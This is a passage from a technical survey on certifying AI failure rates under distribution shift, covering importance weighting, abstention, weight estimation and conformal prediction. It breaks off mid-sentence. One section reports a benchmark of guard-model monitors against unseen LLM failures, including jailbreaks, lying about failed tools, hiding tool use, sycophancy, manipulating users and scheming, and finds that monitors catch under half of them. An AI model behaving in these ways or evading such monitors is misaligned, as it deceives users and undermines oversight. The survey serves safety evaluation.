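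The learner can learn something from an unlabelled target input only if it also appears in the labelled source sample. Otherwise she cannot tell which half it belongs to. This is the birthday problem, in which matches become likely once the number of people is around the square root of the number of days in the year. With a trillion possible inputs and 447,000 samples from each distribution, the expected number of matches is 0.2, so about four times in five there is no match and she can do little better than guess at random.

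This is consistent with the guarantees for weighting with known weights. If the tester knows the weight function, she knows which half the target comes from. She can use the label of a single source input with weight 2 to pick the right classifier. She can also certify it easily, because the mean squared weight is 2, so 10,000 labelled source tests are as informative as 5,000 from the target. Knowing that the weights are at most 2 is far less useful than knowing what they are. This example doesn't show how well a tester can estimate weights in less contrived cases.

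The theorem also does not rule out a useful bound on target risk for a model that is nearly perfect on the source. If the largest weight is 2, a source risk of 0.1% limits the target risk to 0.2%. The bound is useless in the example because each of the two classifiers is wrong on half of the source, so it only limits their target risk to 100%.

A single labelled target input is also enough to resolve the example. More generally, if 299 randomly drawn deployment cases contain no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, without using weights or assuming overlap. Redko and colleagues caution that the impossibility results concern adaptation without target labels, and that the situation may be drastically different when some are available.

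### Smoothness, and prediction sets with unknown weights

Labels that alternate between neighbouring points, or follow no pattern, are unrealistic, so it is natural to assume that similar inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David describes a guarantee under this assumption for a simple algorithm that gives each target input the label of the nearest source input. The guarantee requires covariate shift and label boundaries that mostly run through regions where inputs are rare. The source must also have enough probability in every small region where the target has some, but not necessarily at every point.

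In exchange, the algorithm needs no target data. The main error term shrinks like 1/m^(1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source inputs and d is the number of features. Halving it takes 8 times as much data with two features and 2,048 times as much with ten. So the assumption removes the dependence on the number of possible inputs, but the amount of data needed for images or text is still impractically large unless a few features capture everything that matters.

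Conformal prediction has the same problem. With known weights, it guarantees coverage at any sample size and for any distribution. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, showed that when the weights are unknown, prediction sets with such a guarantee are uninformative. The example with two halves gives some intuition. If inputs are continuous measurements, the tester never sees the same one twice. A method that must work for every possible weight function has to allow for functions that no sample could reveal, so its sets must include wrong answers about as often as right ones.

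They offer an asymptotic guarantee instead. Their method estimates the weights and a model of coverage at each input, and its confidence statement becomes accurate as the samples grow, provided the estimates improve fast enough. It reached the intended coverage in several experiments and was also applied to data on HIV risk in South Africa. But an asymptotic guarantee gives no minimum sample size, so a regulator who accepts it for a particular system is trusting that the available sample is large enough.

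### Inputs that the tests never covered

A certificate is still possible under incomplete overlap if the tester can put an upper bound on how much of deployment she missed. Let u be the probability that a target input is of a kind that never occurs in the source, and let r(x) be the failure rate on input x. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

1. Split the target risk into Σ q(x) · r(x) over covered inputs and the same sum over uncovered inputs.
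2. Under covariate shift, the sum over covered inputs equals the source average of w(x) · L(x, y), as in the weighting identity.
3. No failure rate exceeds 1, so the sum over uncovered inputs is at most u.

Therefore

R(Q) ≤ E_P[ w(x) · L(x, y) ] + u,

where E_P is the average under the source distribution. The penalty that Johansson and colleagues charge for target inputs with too little source data follows the same logic.

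In the routine/hard example, suppose that 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never appeared in testing, and the rest are still half routine and half hard. The covered inputs contribute 0.495 × 1% + 0.495 × 8%, or 4.46%. Adding the full 1% for the uncovered inputs gives an upper bound of about 5.5%. Adding the sampling margin from the empirical Bernstein bound for 10,000 tests brings the certificate to about 7.0%.

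A tester can also use this bound when overlap holds but a few weights are very large. In an earlier version of the example, a rare kind of hard input had a weight of 20, which raised Hoeffding's bound to 29%. If she treats that kind as uncovered, she adds its 2% share of deployment, but the largest remaining weight is below 5, so the bound falls to 12.3%.

The tester's estimate of u depends on what she counts as a kind of input. If she can recognise new kinds and finds none among 300 random deployment inputs, she can say with 95% confidence that u is below 1%, without needing any labels. But if every distinct prompt is its own kind, practically all of deployment is uncovered and the bound is close to 100%. If "questions about medicine" is a single kind, u may be close to zero, but her test questions may differ from users' questions within it, as with the self-harm prompts. Coarser categories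 therefore make the overlap assumption more plausible but the covariate shift assumption less plausible, and she can't determine from unlabelled data how coarse they should be.

She would not have to count every uncovered input as a failure if she knew how failures depend on inputs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees of successful adaptation require either overlap or a known mathematical form for the labelling function. For example, if she knew that the failure rate rose linearly with document length, precise measurements at two lengths would determine it at every other length. But the tests cannot confirm that the relationship stays linear beyond the longest document tested.

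### Abstaining instead of guessing

The best reply to the sceptics is that a system doesn't have to answer every input. If it can hand unfamiliar cases to a human, people have to spend time on the uncovered 1% in the example, but the failure rate across all of deployment stays at about 4.5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a guarantee that holds for arbitrary source and target input distributions, even ones that don't overlap. The learner receives labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and produces a classifier that answers 0 or 1 or rejects the input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of *target* inputs and rejects at most a fraction ε of *source* inputs.

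Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, developed an algorithm for this called Slice-and-Dice:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Separate the inputs for which it predicts 0 from those for which it predicts 1.
3. Within each group, search for a classifier that flags many target inputs but almost no source inputs.
4. Reject the flagged inputs, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

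To see why this works, suppose the original classifier still predicts 0 for many accepted target inputs whose true label is 1. Among the inputs predicted to be 0, the true rule assigns 1 to exactly those target inputs, and to almost no source inputs because the original classifier is nearly always right on the source. The true rule is therefore a classifier of the kind that step 3 looks for, so the search should not have stopped. Without the separation in step 2, this argument would fail, because the true rule also assigns 1 to every source input whose true label is 1.

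Rejectron, the earlier algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, searches for classifiers that agree with the first one on the source data and disagree with it on the target data, then rejects the inputs on which they disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic searches for the same sort of disagreement, which they use to bound the error rather than to decide when to abstain.

The guarantee limits rejections only on the source, because a target that looks nothing like the source may require the system to reject everything. Kalai and Kanade show that, in general, the rejection rate on the target is at most ε plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. In the original routine/hard example this distance is 40 percentage points, so with ε at 1% the system might reject up to 41% of deployment inputs.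 A bound on the weights gives a much better limit here. If no weight is above 5, a system that rejects 1% of the source rejects at most 5% of the target. The tester can also measure the rejection rate directly on unlabelled target inputs, which she cannot do with the error rate.

This is an advance on the impossibility theorems, but it still needs assumptions that the data can't check. The true rule has to be the same in source and target and belong to a known family with a limited VC dimension. With the scanner that adds 5 units to every reading, the system would accept many shifted readings as ordinary and misclassify them. The theory also assumes labels without noise, but two patients with identical scans may have different diagnoses.

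Computation is a further obstacle. Simple rules such as "fever and cough and no rash" are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient algorithm of this kind for them would also solve a longstanding open problem, learning rules that join many such combinations with "or". The number of examples required also grows with the VC dimension, which is a problem for large neural networks.

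Whether abstention is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected cases. A radiologist can read the scans that a pneumonia detector rejects, if there are not too many. A vehicle that meets an unfamiliar object at speed cannot hand the decision to a human, and braking may also be dangerous.

### Detecting unfamiliar failures in language models

Developers of language models already use something like abstention. A guard model, a classifier trained on safe and unsafe conversations, checks the exchange and can block a reply or send it for review. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such monitors detect kinds of failure missing from their training data.

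Existing guard models have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations. They tested these models on 10,235 conversations covering seven kinds of failure kept out of training. Four of the test sets had unusual prompts and covered jailbreaks, insecure code, lying about missing or failed tools, and hiding the use of tools. The other three had ordinary prompts, but the replies were extremely sycophantic, tried to control the user, or showed the model scheming.

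To check that these failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for the distinctive feature of each test set. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

They combined the guard models with detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is, whether or not it looks harmful. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal activations are from their average on the training data, relative to their normal spread. They also tried disagreement among several models and a method based on instruction tuning. To compare monitors fairly, they set alarm thresholds so that each monitor flagged only a small share of familiar, safe conversations.

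The guard model alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding both the perplexity and the Mahalanobis detectors raised this to 45%, a larger gain than from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This supports using such detectors, but the combination still missed more than half of the failures. If the untested 1% in the routine/hard example always led to failure, and a monitor caught these failures at the benchmark's average rate, undetected failures would make up 0.61% of deployment with the guard model alone and 0.55% with the detectors added.

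The deliberately narrow training set makes this a hard test, and commercial monitors trained on more kinds of failure may do better. Unusual conversations are often harmless, though, and a detector that flags them adds work for reviewers. The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure such false alarms. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that these stop being unusual.

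The three test sets with ordinary prompts pose the hardest problem for a tester who relies on overlap. She could compare deployment prompts with test prompts, find every kind covered, and set u to zero. But she would have to examine the replies to learn whether the model had started to flatter or manipulate its users, because the prompts would not show it.

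## Can the weights be estimated well enough?

Certificates built on weighted data assume that the weights are known, and the impossibility theorems show that no method can learn them from samples for every possible shift. Most testers have an easier problem, because they have unlabelled inputs from both distributions and some idea of how the two differ. That is often enough to estimate usable weights if only a few features of the inputs have changed. Estimation is much harder when hundreds have changed, and even exact weights may then be useless.

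### Four estimators

Most methods estimate the ratio q/p directly instead of estimating p and q separately and dividing, because a small error in p becomes a large error in the ratio wherever p is close to zero. Let ŵ be the estimated weight, and suppose the tester has n_P source inputs, x_i, and n_Q target inputs, z_j.

A common method is to pool the inputs and train a domain classifier on them. By Bayes' rule, the probability η(x) that an input x from the pool came from the target is

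η(x) = n_Q · q(x) / ( n_P · p(x) + n_Q · q(x) ).

Solving for the ratio gives

w(x) = (n_P / n_Q) · η(x) / (1 − η(x)).

The first factor corrects for the sample sizes. Suppose the tester pools 10,000 source inputs and 2,000 target inputs from the routine/hard example. The pool then contains 1,000 hard inputs from each distribution, so a good classifier gives a hard input a one-half probability of coming from the target. The odds are 1, and multiplying by 10,000/2,000 gives the correct weight of 5. Without the correction, every weight would be five times too small.

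Least-squares importance fitting looks for the ŵ with the smallest mean squared error under P. The tester doesn't know w, but when she expands the square, only one term contains both w and ŵ. That term is the source average of w · ŵ, which equals the target average of ŵ by the weighting identity. So she can minimise

(1/2n_P) Σ ŵ(x_i)² − (1/n_Q) Σ ŵ(z_j).

The variant uLSIF ("unconstrained" least-squares fitting) builds ŵ from a fixed set of simple functions, penalises large coefficients and allows negative weights during fitting, so the solution comes from a single system of linear equations.

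KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, maximises

(1/n_Q) Σ ln ŵ(z_j)

on condition that ŵ averages 1 over the source inputs. This brings the reweighted source as close as possible to the target in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Between the target and the original source, that divergence is the target average of ln w.

Kernel mean matching chooses a weight for each source input without fitting a function. It minimises

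‖ (1/n_P) Σ w_i · φ(x_i) − (1/n_Q) Σ φ(z_j) ‖²,

where φ(x) is a long, often infinite, list of features, and the computer needs only a similarity score for each pair of inputs. The weights must lie between 0 and a chosen limit B, and their average must be close to 1. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, prefer this method for conformal prediction, since a domain classifier can produce extreme weights where the source has few inputs, and the limit B rules them out.

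All four methods work well in the routine/hard example because each reduces to comparing how often the two kinds of input occur. With 2,000 target inputs, the standard error on the share of hard ones is 1.1 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the estimated target risk by only 0.08 points. The methods work less well when each input has many features and no two inputs are alike.

### Why many features hurt

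Suppose each of 100 independent features follows a standard normal distribution in the source, and the target shifts every one of them by half a standard deviation. The best classifier using a single feature would identify the distribution correctly only 60% of the time. The mean squared weight for one feature is e^0.25, or about 1.28, which is harmless. But because the features are independent, their mean squared weights multiply, giving e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, for all 100.

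This is the same number as in the earlier example where a single feature shifted by five standard deviations. The two problems are geometrically identical, because 100 perpendicular steps of half a unit end up 5 units from the start. Among a million source inputs, the one furthest in the direction of the shift typically lies about 4.75 units out, and about 60% of the target distribution lies beyond it. The tester therefore has no evidence about most deployment inputs, even though each feature looks almost unchanged.

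The mean squared weight can overstate the number of samples needed, since extremely rare inputs with enormous weights may dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that in fairly general settings this number is close to the exponential of the KL divergence. Here the divergence is 12.5, which gives about 270,000 samples instead of tens of billions. That figure is reliable only if ln w varies little across the target. Its standard deviation here is 5, and a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the weight by about 150, so the real requirement is much higher, and a million samples are too few.

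With many features, assuming that the weights are bounded is a much stronger assumption than it looks. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2021), which studies comparisons between treated and untreated patients, shows that bounding the ratio limits the total difference between two distributions, so the average difference per feature must shrink as the number of features grows. If no weight is above 20, the KL divergence is at most ln 20, or 3.0. Divergences of independent features add up, so 100 of them can average at most 0.03 each. For a normally distributed feature, this corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 10,000 features, the shift is about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

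High dimension also makes the ratio harder to estimate. In the example with 100 features, an ideal domain classifier is right 99.4% of the time. At a typical target input, it gives a probability of 0.9999963, which corresponds to a weight of 268,000. A classifier that gave 0.99999 instead would be just as accurate, and its training loss at that input would be almost the same, but the weight would drop to 100,000. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that ratios from a single classifier become inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeds a few tens.

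Their remedy is to construct intermediate distributions between source and target, estimate the ratio across each small gap and multiply the results. Ten steps of half a standard deviation would cover the distance in the example, and each step would be easy to estimate. But the mean squared weight would still be e²⁵. Telescoping can produce a good estimate of w, but it doesn't reduce the precision lost by weighting with w.

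### Clipping

The simplest way to get that precision back is to replace every weight above some limit B with B. The bias from doing this is easy to bound. Split w into min(w, B) and the excess above B. No loss is greater than 1, so

R(Q) ≤ E_P[ min(w, B) · L ] + Δ_B, where Δ_B = E_P[ max(w − B, 0) ] = 1 − E_P[ min(w, B) ].

Δ_B is the share of the target distribution that clipping removes. In the version of the routine/hard example with a rare input of weight 20, clipping at 5 makes this 0.1% × 15, or 1.5%. Adding it to the clipped average of 4.4% and Hoeffding's margin of 6.1 points gives an upper bound of 12.0%, compared with 29% without clipping. The bound is also slightly lower than the 12.3% from treating the rare kind as uncovered, because clipping keeps some of the evidence about it.

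Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, give an example in which clipping barely loosens the bound. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, and 1% of deployment inputs move into a cube in one corner with sides a tenth as long. The weight there is about 100 million, so 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 0.01, even though the two distributions differ by only 1%. Clipping all the weights at 1 adds one percentage point to the bound and raises the effective sample size to nearly 10,000.

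Clipping doesn't help in the example with 100 shifted features, because it is meant to remove the variance from a few extreme inputs, and here most deployment inputs are extreme. A limit of 100 throws away 91% of the target, and a limit of 10,000 still throws away 67%.

Earlier users of clipping estimated the weights first and clipped them afterwards. Wang and Goel put the limit into the least-squares fit itself, so the estimator doesn't need to determine how large the largest weights are. The amount of data their guarantee requires then depends on B and not on the higher moments of the true weights. They also show how to estimate Δ_B from unlabelled source inputs, by averaging the clipped weights and subtracting the result from 1. The tester can then compensate for clipping by raising the coverage target in weighted conformal prediction by at least Δ_B. If she wants 90% coverage and clipping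 removes 1.5% of the deployment distribution, she sets the target to at least 91.5%.

This guarantee assumes that the true ratio belongs, at least approximately, to a known family of limited complexity. The required number of source inputs also includes a term proportional to B⁴/ε², where B is the upper bound on the weights and ε is their allowed mean squared error. If the weights go up to 5 and their mean absolute error must be at most 0.05, setting ε to 0.05² = 0.0025 makes B⁴/ε² equal to 100 million, before constants. Real shifts may need far fewer inputs, but a certificate would have to justify its sample size with this theorem or another argument.

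### Relative ratios

Another way to avoid huge weights is to compare the target with a mixture of source and target. The relative ratio is

φ(x) = q(x) / ( (1 − a) · p(x) + a · q(x) ) = w(x) / ( a · w(x) + 1 − a ),

which never exceeds 1/a. With a = ½, a weight of 5 becomes 1.67 and a weight of 20 becomes 1.90. This is a smoother function and easier to learn, but it is no longer the right weight for source data. In the routine/hard example, relative ratios used as weights give an estimate of 2.0%, or 2.4% after rescaling them to average 1. The true target risk is 4.5%.

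In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate φ, cap it just below 1/a, and convert it back to the weight w = (1 − a)φ / (1 − aφ). The cap matters because this formula magnifies errors when φ is close to 1/a. With a = ½, raising φ by 0.05 changes a weight of 1 to about 1.1, but a weight of 20 to about 43.

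They prove convergence rates for unbounded ratios, provided that the weights have a finite moment of some order above 2 and that φ is smooth enough. Unbounded weights aren't always harmful. In their example, the source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target has density −ln x, so the weight grows without limit near 0, but its mean square is only 2. To turn such a rate into a certificate, the tester would also need numerical bounds on the smoothness of φ and on the moments of w, and she knows neither.

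### Weighting features instead of inputs

Much of the change between source and target may not affect whether the system fails. If failures depend on only four of the 100 shifted features, the tester can ignore the others. The mean squared weight for those four is e, about 2.7, so 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 3,700 instead of practically zero.

The weight of a feature value is the average of the original weights over all source inputs that share it. Averaging never increases the mean square, so feature-space weights are at least as stable as the originals. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) use feature-space weights in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. They learn features from labelled source data, train a domain classifier on those features to get the weights, and then fit a predictor with the weighted data.

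They also bound the predictor's excess error, the amount by which it does worse than the best possible predictor. As the amount of data n grows, the bound shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+p)) for p original inputs and like n^(−β/(2β+d)) for d features, where β measures how smooth the functions involved are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much data for 100 inputs and 16 times as much for four features. On six synthetic and real datasets, their method had the highest average target accuracy of four variants with feature learning and weighting each turned on or off.

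These rates hold only if the features preserve covariate shift. Jiao and colleagues assume that the features are sufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the outcome. They also assume that the outcome depends on the features in the same way in source and target. The features in the earlier example, which merged routine and hard inputs, do not satisfy these assumptions.

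For a tester grading an existing model, the features must also capture whatever affects the model's output, because her loss depends on that output as well as on the true outcome. If a pneumonia detector's output depends on a hospital's logo in the corner of a scan, the logo affects the failure rate even though it has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. For a language model, any part of the prompt may change the reply.

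A tester can use labelled source data to check whether failures still depend on the discarded information once the features are known. The check is weak for inputs that are rare in the source, which are the ones that receive large weights. Jiao and colleagues include terms for the lost information and for the resulting change in how the outcome depends on the features, but a tester can't measure the second term without target labels.

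### Limiting the claim to well-covered inputs

Laghuvarapu and colleagues' method chooses which target inputs to make a claim about. It assigns a weight to each source input and a number between 0 and 1 to each target input for how much to include it, with at least a chosen share included overall. It optimises the weights and these numbers together to make the two weighted samples as alike as possible. In practice, most of the numbers end up near 0 or 1. The tester drops the target inputs with low numbers, runs kernel mean matching again on the rest, and claims coverage only for those. On benchmarks for predicting molecular properties, the method reduced the gap between claimed and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

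Their theorem bounds this gap for ordinary kernel mean matching. Apart from a small approximation term, the gap is at most

K · D + ( 5 + √(½ ln(1/δ)) ) / √ESS.

D is the distance between the weighted source and the target after matching, and ESS is the effective sample size. The tester can estimate both without labels. K depends on how the conformal scores vary with the input, so the tester cannot estimate it from unlabelled data. In the routine/hard example, where the effective sample size is 3,600, the second term alone is 10.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to one point would take an effective sample size of about 390,000. The theorem explains why closer matching and steadier weights improve coverage, but it is too loose to certify much at ordinary sample sizes.

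### Exact and estimated weights side by side

An engineering benchmark suggests that with few features, estimating the weights is a smaller problem than sample size. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven datasets with between 4 and 15 input features. Each method had to predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete or the output of a power plant, by giving an interval that contained the true value 95% of the time. The weights came from a simple domain classifier.

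On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues built the shift from a known formula, weighted conformal prediction covered 95% of the true values on average and 92% in the worst subgroup when the shift was moderate and preserved overlap. The same model without weights covered 91% and 83%. The weighted method sometimes returned an infinite interval, which they count as abstaining. It abstained on 76% of inputs in the dataset with an effective sample size of 7, and on at most 1% in datasets where that size was above 120.

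They knew the true weights for the six datasets, so they repeated the test with those. The method then abstained on 28% of inputs instead of 26%, and coverage on the answered inputs was 94% instead of 95%, a difference well within chance. So knowing the weights perfectly would not have improved the results. This is good evidence that weights can be estimated well enough for shifts along one known variable in low dimension, but it doesn't carry over to shifts in hundreds of features.

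In five of the datasets, the researchers also created a severe shift with no overlap, such as concrete older than any in the source. The weighted method correctly abstained on 98% of these inputs. In the concrete dataset, however, it answered about 3% of them, and its intervals covered only 67% of the true values. The effective sample size for concrete was higher under the severe shift (60) than under the moderate one (38), so it did not reveal the problem. It is calculated from the weights of source inputs, so it can seem adequate even when the target does not overlap the source.

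### How weight error enters a certificate

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, separate the error of a weighted estimate into a bias from using the wrong weights and an ordinary sampling error. More tests reduce only the second. For a failure rate, the bias is at most

Δ_w = E_P[ |ŵ − w| ].

They train a neural network to estimate the ratio under constraints that the true ratio must satisfy. Its average over the source must be 1, and the weighted source averages of selected features must match their target averages. A penalty on the mean squared weight keeps the effective sample size up. They then derive a PAC-Bayes bound for a model drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. The bound is looser the further that distribution is from one fixed in advance. Their "anytime" version holds simultaneously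 at every sample size above a minimum, so a developer can check results as they come in and stop when she likes.

In experiments on tabular data, the network reduced target error compared with unweighted training and older ratio estimators. One of the fixed-sample bounds failed, and its success across data splits correlated with the size of a shift in the labels, which the method assumes does not occur.

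*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) gives a more informative bound on the bias. Let r(x) be the failure rate on input x, and let Δ_s be half the difference between the highest and lowest values of r(x).

1. Under covariate shift, the error from using ŵ is the source average of (w − ŵ) · r(x).
2. Both sets of weights average 1, so the source average of w − ŵ is zero. Subtracting any constant from r(x) therefore leaves the error unchanged.
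3. Subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest failure rates. What remains is never larger than Δ_s in either direction.
4. The error is therefore at most Δ_w · Δ_s.

Wrong weights and differences in failure rate between kinds of input do harm only when they occur together. Lou and Luo also construct a case in which the error comes arbitrarily close to this product, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

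Suppose that half the hard test inputs in the routine/hard example concern mathematics, where the system fails 2% of the time, and half concern medicine, where it fails 14% of the time. The average failure rate on hard test inputs is still 8%. In deployment, all the hard inputs are medical. The true weights are 0.556 for routine inputs, 0 for mathematics and 10 for medicine, and the true target risk is 7.5%.

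A tester whose estimator can distinguish only routine from hard inputs will give all hard inputs a weight of 5 and report 4.5%. Her weights pass both checks because they average 1 and exactly reproduce the share of hard inputs in deployment. Her effective sample size is 3,600, which looks better than the roughly 1,900 she would get with the true weights. Δ_w is 0.5 and Δ_s is 6.5 percentage points, so their product is 3.25 points, close to the actual error of 3 points. The simpler bound, Δ_w alone, is 50 points.

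The product would not have helped her in practice, though, because her estimate of how much failure rates vary omits the same distinction as her weights. She knows only the failure rates for the kinds of input she distinguishes, 1% and 8%, so she would put Δ_s at 3.5 points. Even if someone told her the correct value of Δ_w, she would allow for an error of only 1.75 points.

### The full bound, and what happened in tests

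Lou and Luo's method chooses a threshold for a conformal predictor or another system that becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. It multiplies each calibration case's weight by a random number, adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and computes the failure rate at every threshold. It repeats this many times and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the failure rate under the limit α in 95% of the repetitions. The random numbers represent uncertainty about which calibration cases were sampled, but not uncertainty about the weights.

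The accompanying certificate makes up for this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ α + Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_c + M,

where Δ_c is the effect of any conditional shift and M is a sampling margin. In its basic form M is large, because it has to hold for all thresholds at once. With 10,000 calibration cases, a largest weight of 5 and 95% confidence, it is about 25 percentage points.

The method does much better in experiments than this margin suggests. The table shows how often the true risk exceeded a limit of 10%, which was meant to happen at most 5% of the time. The average-only method uses weights but controls only the average risk across calibration sets.

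| Task | No weights | Average-only | Lou and Luo, estimated weights | Lou and Luo, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% | not known |

The PovertyMap figures, for predicting wealth in countries left out of the calibration data, cover only the 747 of 2,600 attempted splits that passed a check for overlap. The method worked on a natural shift, but the researchers had to set aside more than 70% of the splits before using it.

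The unweighted methods did worse with more calibration data. In a task with several outcomes per input, one unweighted method exceeded its limit in only 5.7% of trials with 10 calibration cases, because its margin happened to be wide enough to cover the shift. With 250 cases the margin was narrower, and the method exceeded its limit in every trial.

A variation on the Fashion-MNIST experiment shows how estimated weights can go wrong. The researchers had shifted the data towards images that were hard for the clothing classifier. When the domain classifier was given the clothing classifier's predicted probabilities together with summary measures of its uncertainty, the risk exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time. When it was given only the raw probabilities, the risk exceeded the limit 28.0% of the time. The raw probabilities contain the same information, but the simple domain classifier could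 not use them to represent this shift, so its weights came out too even. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the full sample and no overlap check detected the problem, because weights that underestimate a shift look much like correct weights for a small one.

### What the tester can check before deployment

The table lists the sources of error and what data can reveal about them.

| Source of error | Data needed | What the tester can learn |
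|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Labelled source data and a limit on the estimated weights | An upper bound |
| Clipping | Unlabelled source data and accurate clipped weights | A close estimate |
| Wrong weights (Δ_w) | Unlabelled source and target data | A lower bound, but an upper bound only with assumptions about the ratio |
| Varying failure rates (Δ_s) | Labelled source data | The variation among the kinds of input she distinguishes |
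| Conditional shift (Δ_c) | Labelled target data | Nothing without those labels |

The lower bound on Δ_w comes from training a new classifier to tell the *reweighted* source from the target. With perfect weights, no classifier could do better than chance. In the example with two kinds of hard input, a classifier that recognised mathematics would find it in a quarter of the reweighted source and nowhere in the target, which proves Δ_w is at least 0.5. But if the new classifier finds no difference, the weights may still be wrong in a way it can't detect.

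Lou and Luo conclude that Δ_w is not identifiable, while Wang and Goel prove an upper bound on a closely related error. The results are compatible because the upper bound requires knowing a family of functions that contains the true ratio. The tester may have good reason to believe that a particular family contains it if she designed the shift, or if the shift acts on a few recorded variables. She probably has no such reason if she is comparing a benchmark with whatever users send.

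### Text inputs

These experiments mostly concern images, molecules and tables of measurements. Prompts are harder to handle because the tester must first turn them into numbers, for example with an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. If these numbers were independent and normally distributed, a shift in the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation would give a mean squared weight of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and 10,000 test prompts would be worth less than one prompt from deployment. Small shifts in many coordinates can therefore add up to make weighting useless. Weighting might still work for text, because real embeddings have correlated coordinates and many may be irrelevant to failures.

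An experiment with a known answer would be more informative:

1. Collect a large set of real conversations, have a model reply to them, and grade every reply.
2. Assign each conversation to the source or the target at random, with a probability that depends on its text. The experimenter then knows the true weights, and covariate shift holds by construction.
3. Give another team the graded source replies and the ungraded target conversations, without saying what the probability depended on.
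4. Have that team estimate the weights and issue a certificate.
5. Compare the certificate with the target failure rate from the hidden grades, and the estimated weights with the true ones.
6. Repeat this for many shifts, including subtle ones that the team's method was not designed for.

If 95% certificates failed at most about 5% of the time within each class of shift, that would be evidence that testers can estimate weights for text. If they failed as often as the certificates with misspecified weights did on Fashion-MNIST, testers would need to know much more about the shift in advance. Pooling all the shifts could hide such failures, since a method might do well on changes of topic and badly on changes of tone.

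The experimenters would also have to keep each user's conversations together when dividing the data. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on randomly chosen measurements from turbofan engines instead of on whole engines, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, even without a shift. Conversations from one user may resemble each other, as measurements from one engine do.

This experiment would still not show that a hand-written benchmark can stand in for user traffic, because resampling one collection guarantees an overlap that the benchmark may lack. Testing that requires grading replies from deployment. If the failure rate is 4.5%, a random sample of 5,000 graded replies estimates it to within about 0.6 percentage points. This audit makes the weighted estimate unnecessary for that release, but audits of several releases would give the developer a record of the weighted estimates'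 past errors, as deployment simulation does.

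## Does the relation between input and outcome stay the same?

A safety certificate can be false even with perfect weights and full overlap. The weights adjust for how often each kind of input occurs in deployment, but the failure rate for each kind is still estimated from the test data. If the same input fails more often in deployment than it did in the test, the certified failure rate is too low.

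Suppose a company plans to install the system from the routine/hard example at two sites, A and B. Half the inputs at each site are hard. The system fails on hard inputs more often at site B than at site A, for some reason that the test data do not record.

| Input | Share of source | Share at each site | Failure rate in source | Failure rate at A | Failure rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
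| Hard | 10% | 50% | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 10.5% |

Before release, the tester has her labelled tests and unlabelled inputs from each site. The unlabelled inputs are draws from q(x), which is the same at A and B, so her domain classifier, effective sample size and overlap checks will look the same at both sites. She issues both sites the 6.1% certificate from the empirical Bernstein bound, but it is false at site B. A certificate valid at both sites has to be at least 10.5%. If she cannot rule out any change in the relation between input and outcome, however large, the certificate has to be 100%, because her data are also consistent with a site where every input leads to a failure.

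Unlike her, researchers who have labels from both the source and the target can measure how often real shifts resemble site B.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to do this. Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the failure rates on input x in the source and the target. We can compare them only on inputs that occur in both, so the method uses a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

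s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) ).

The increase in risk then splits into three terms:

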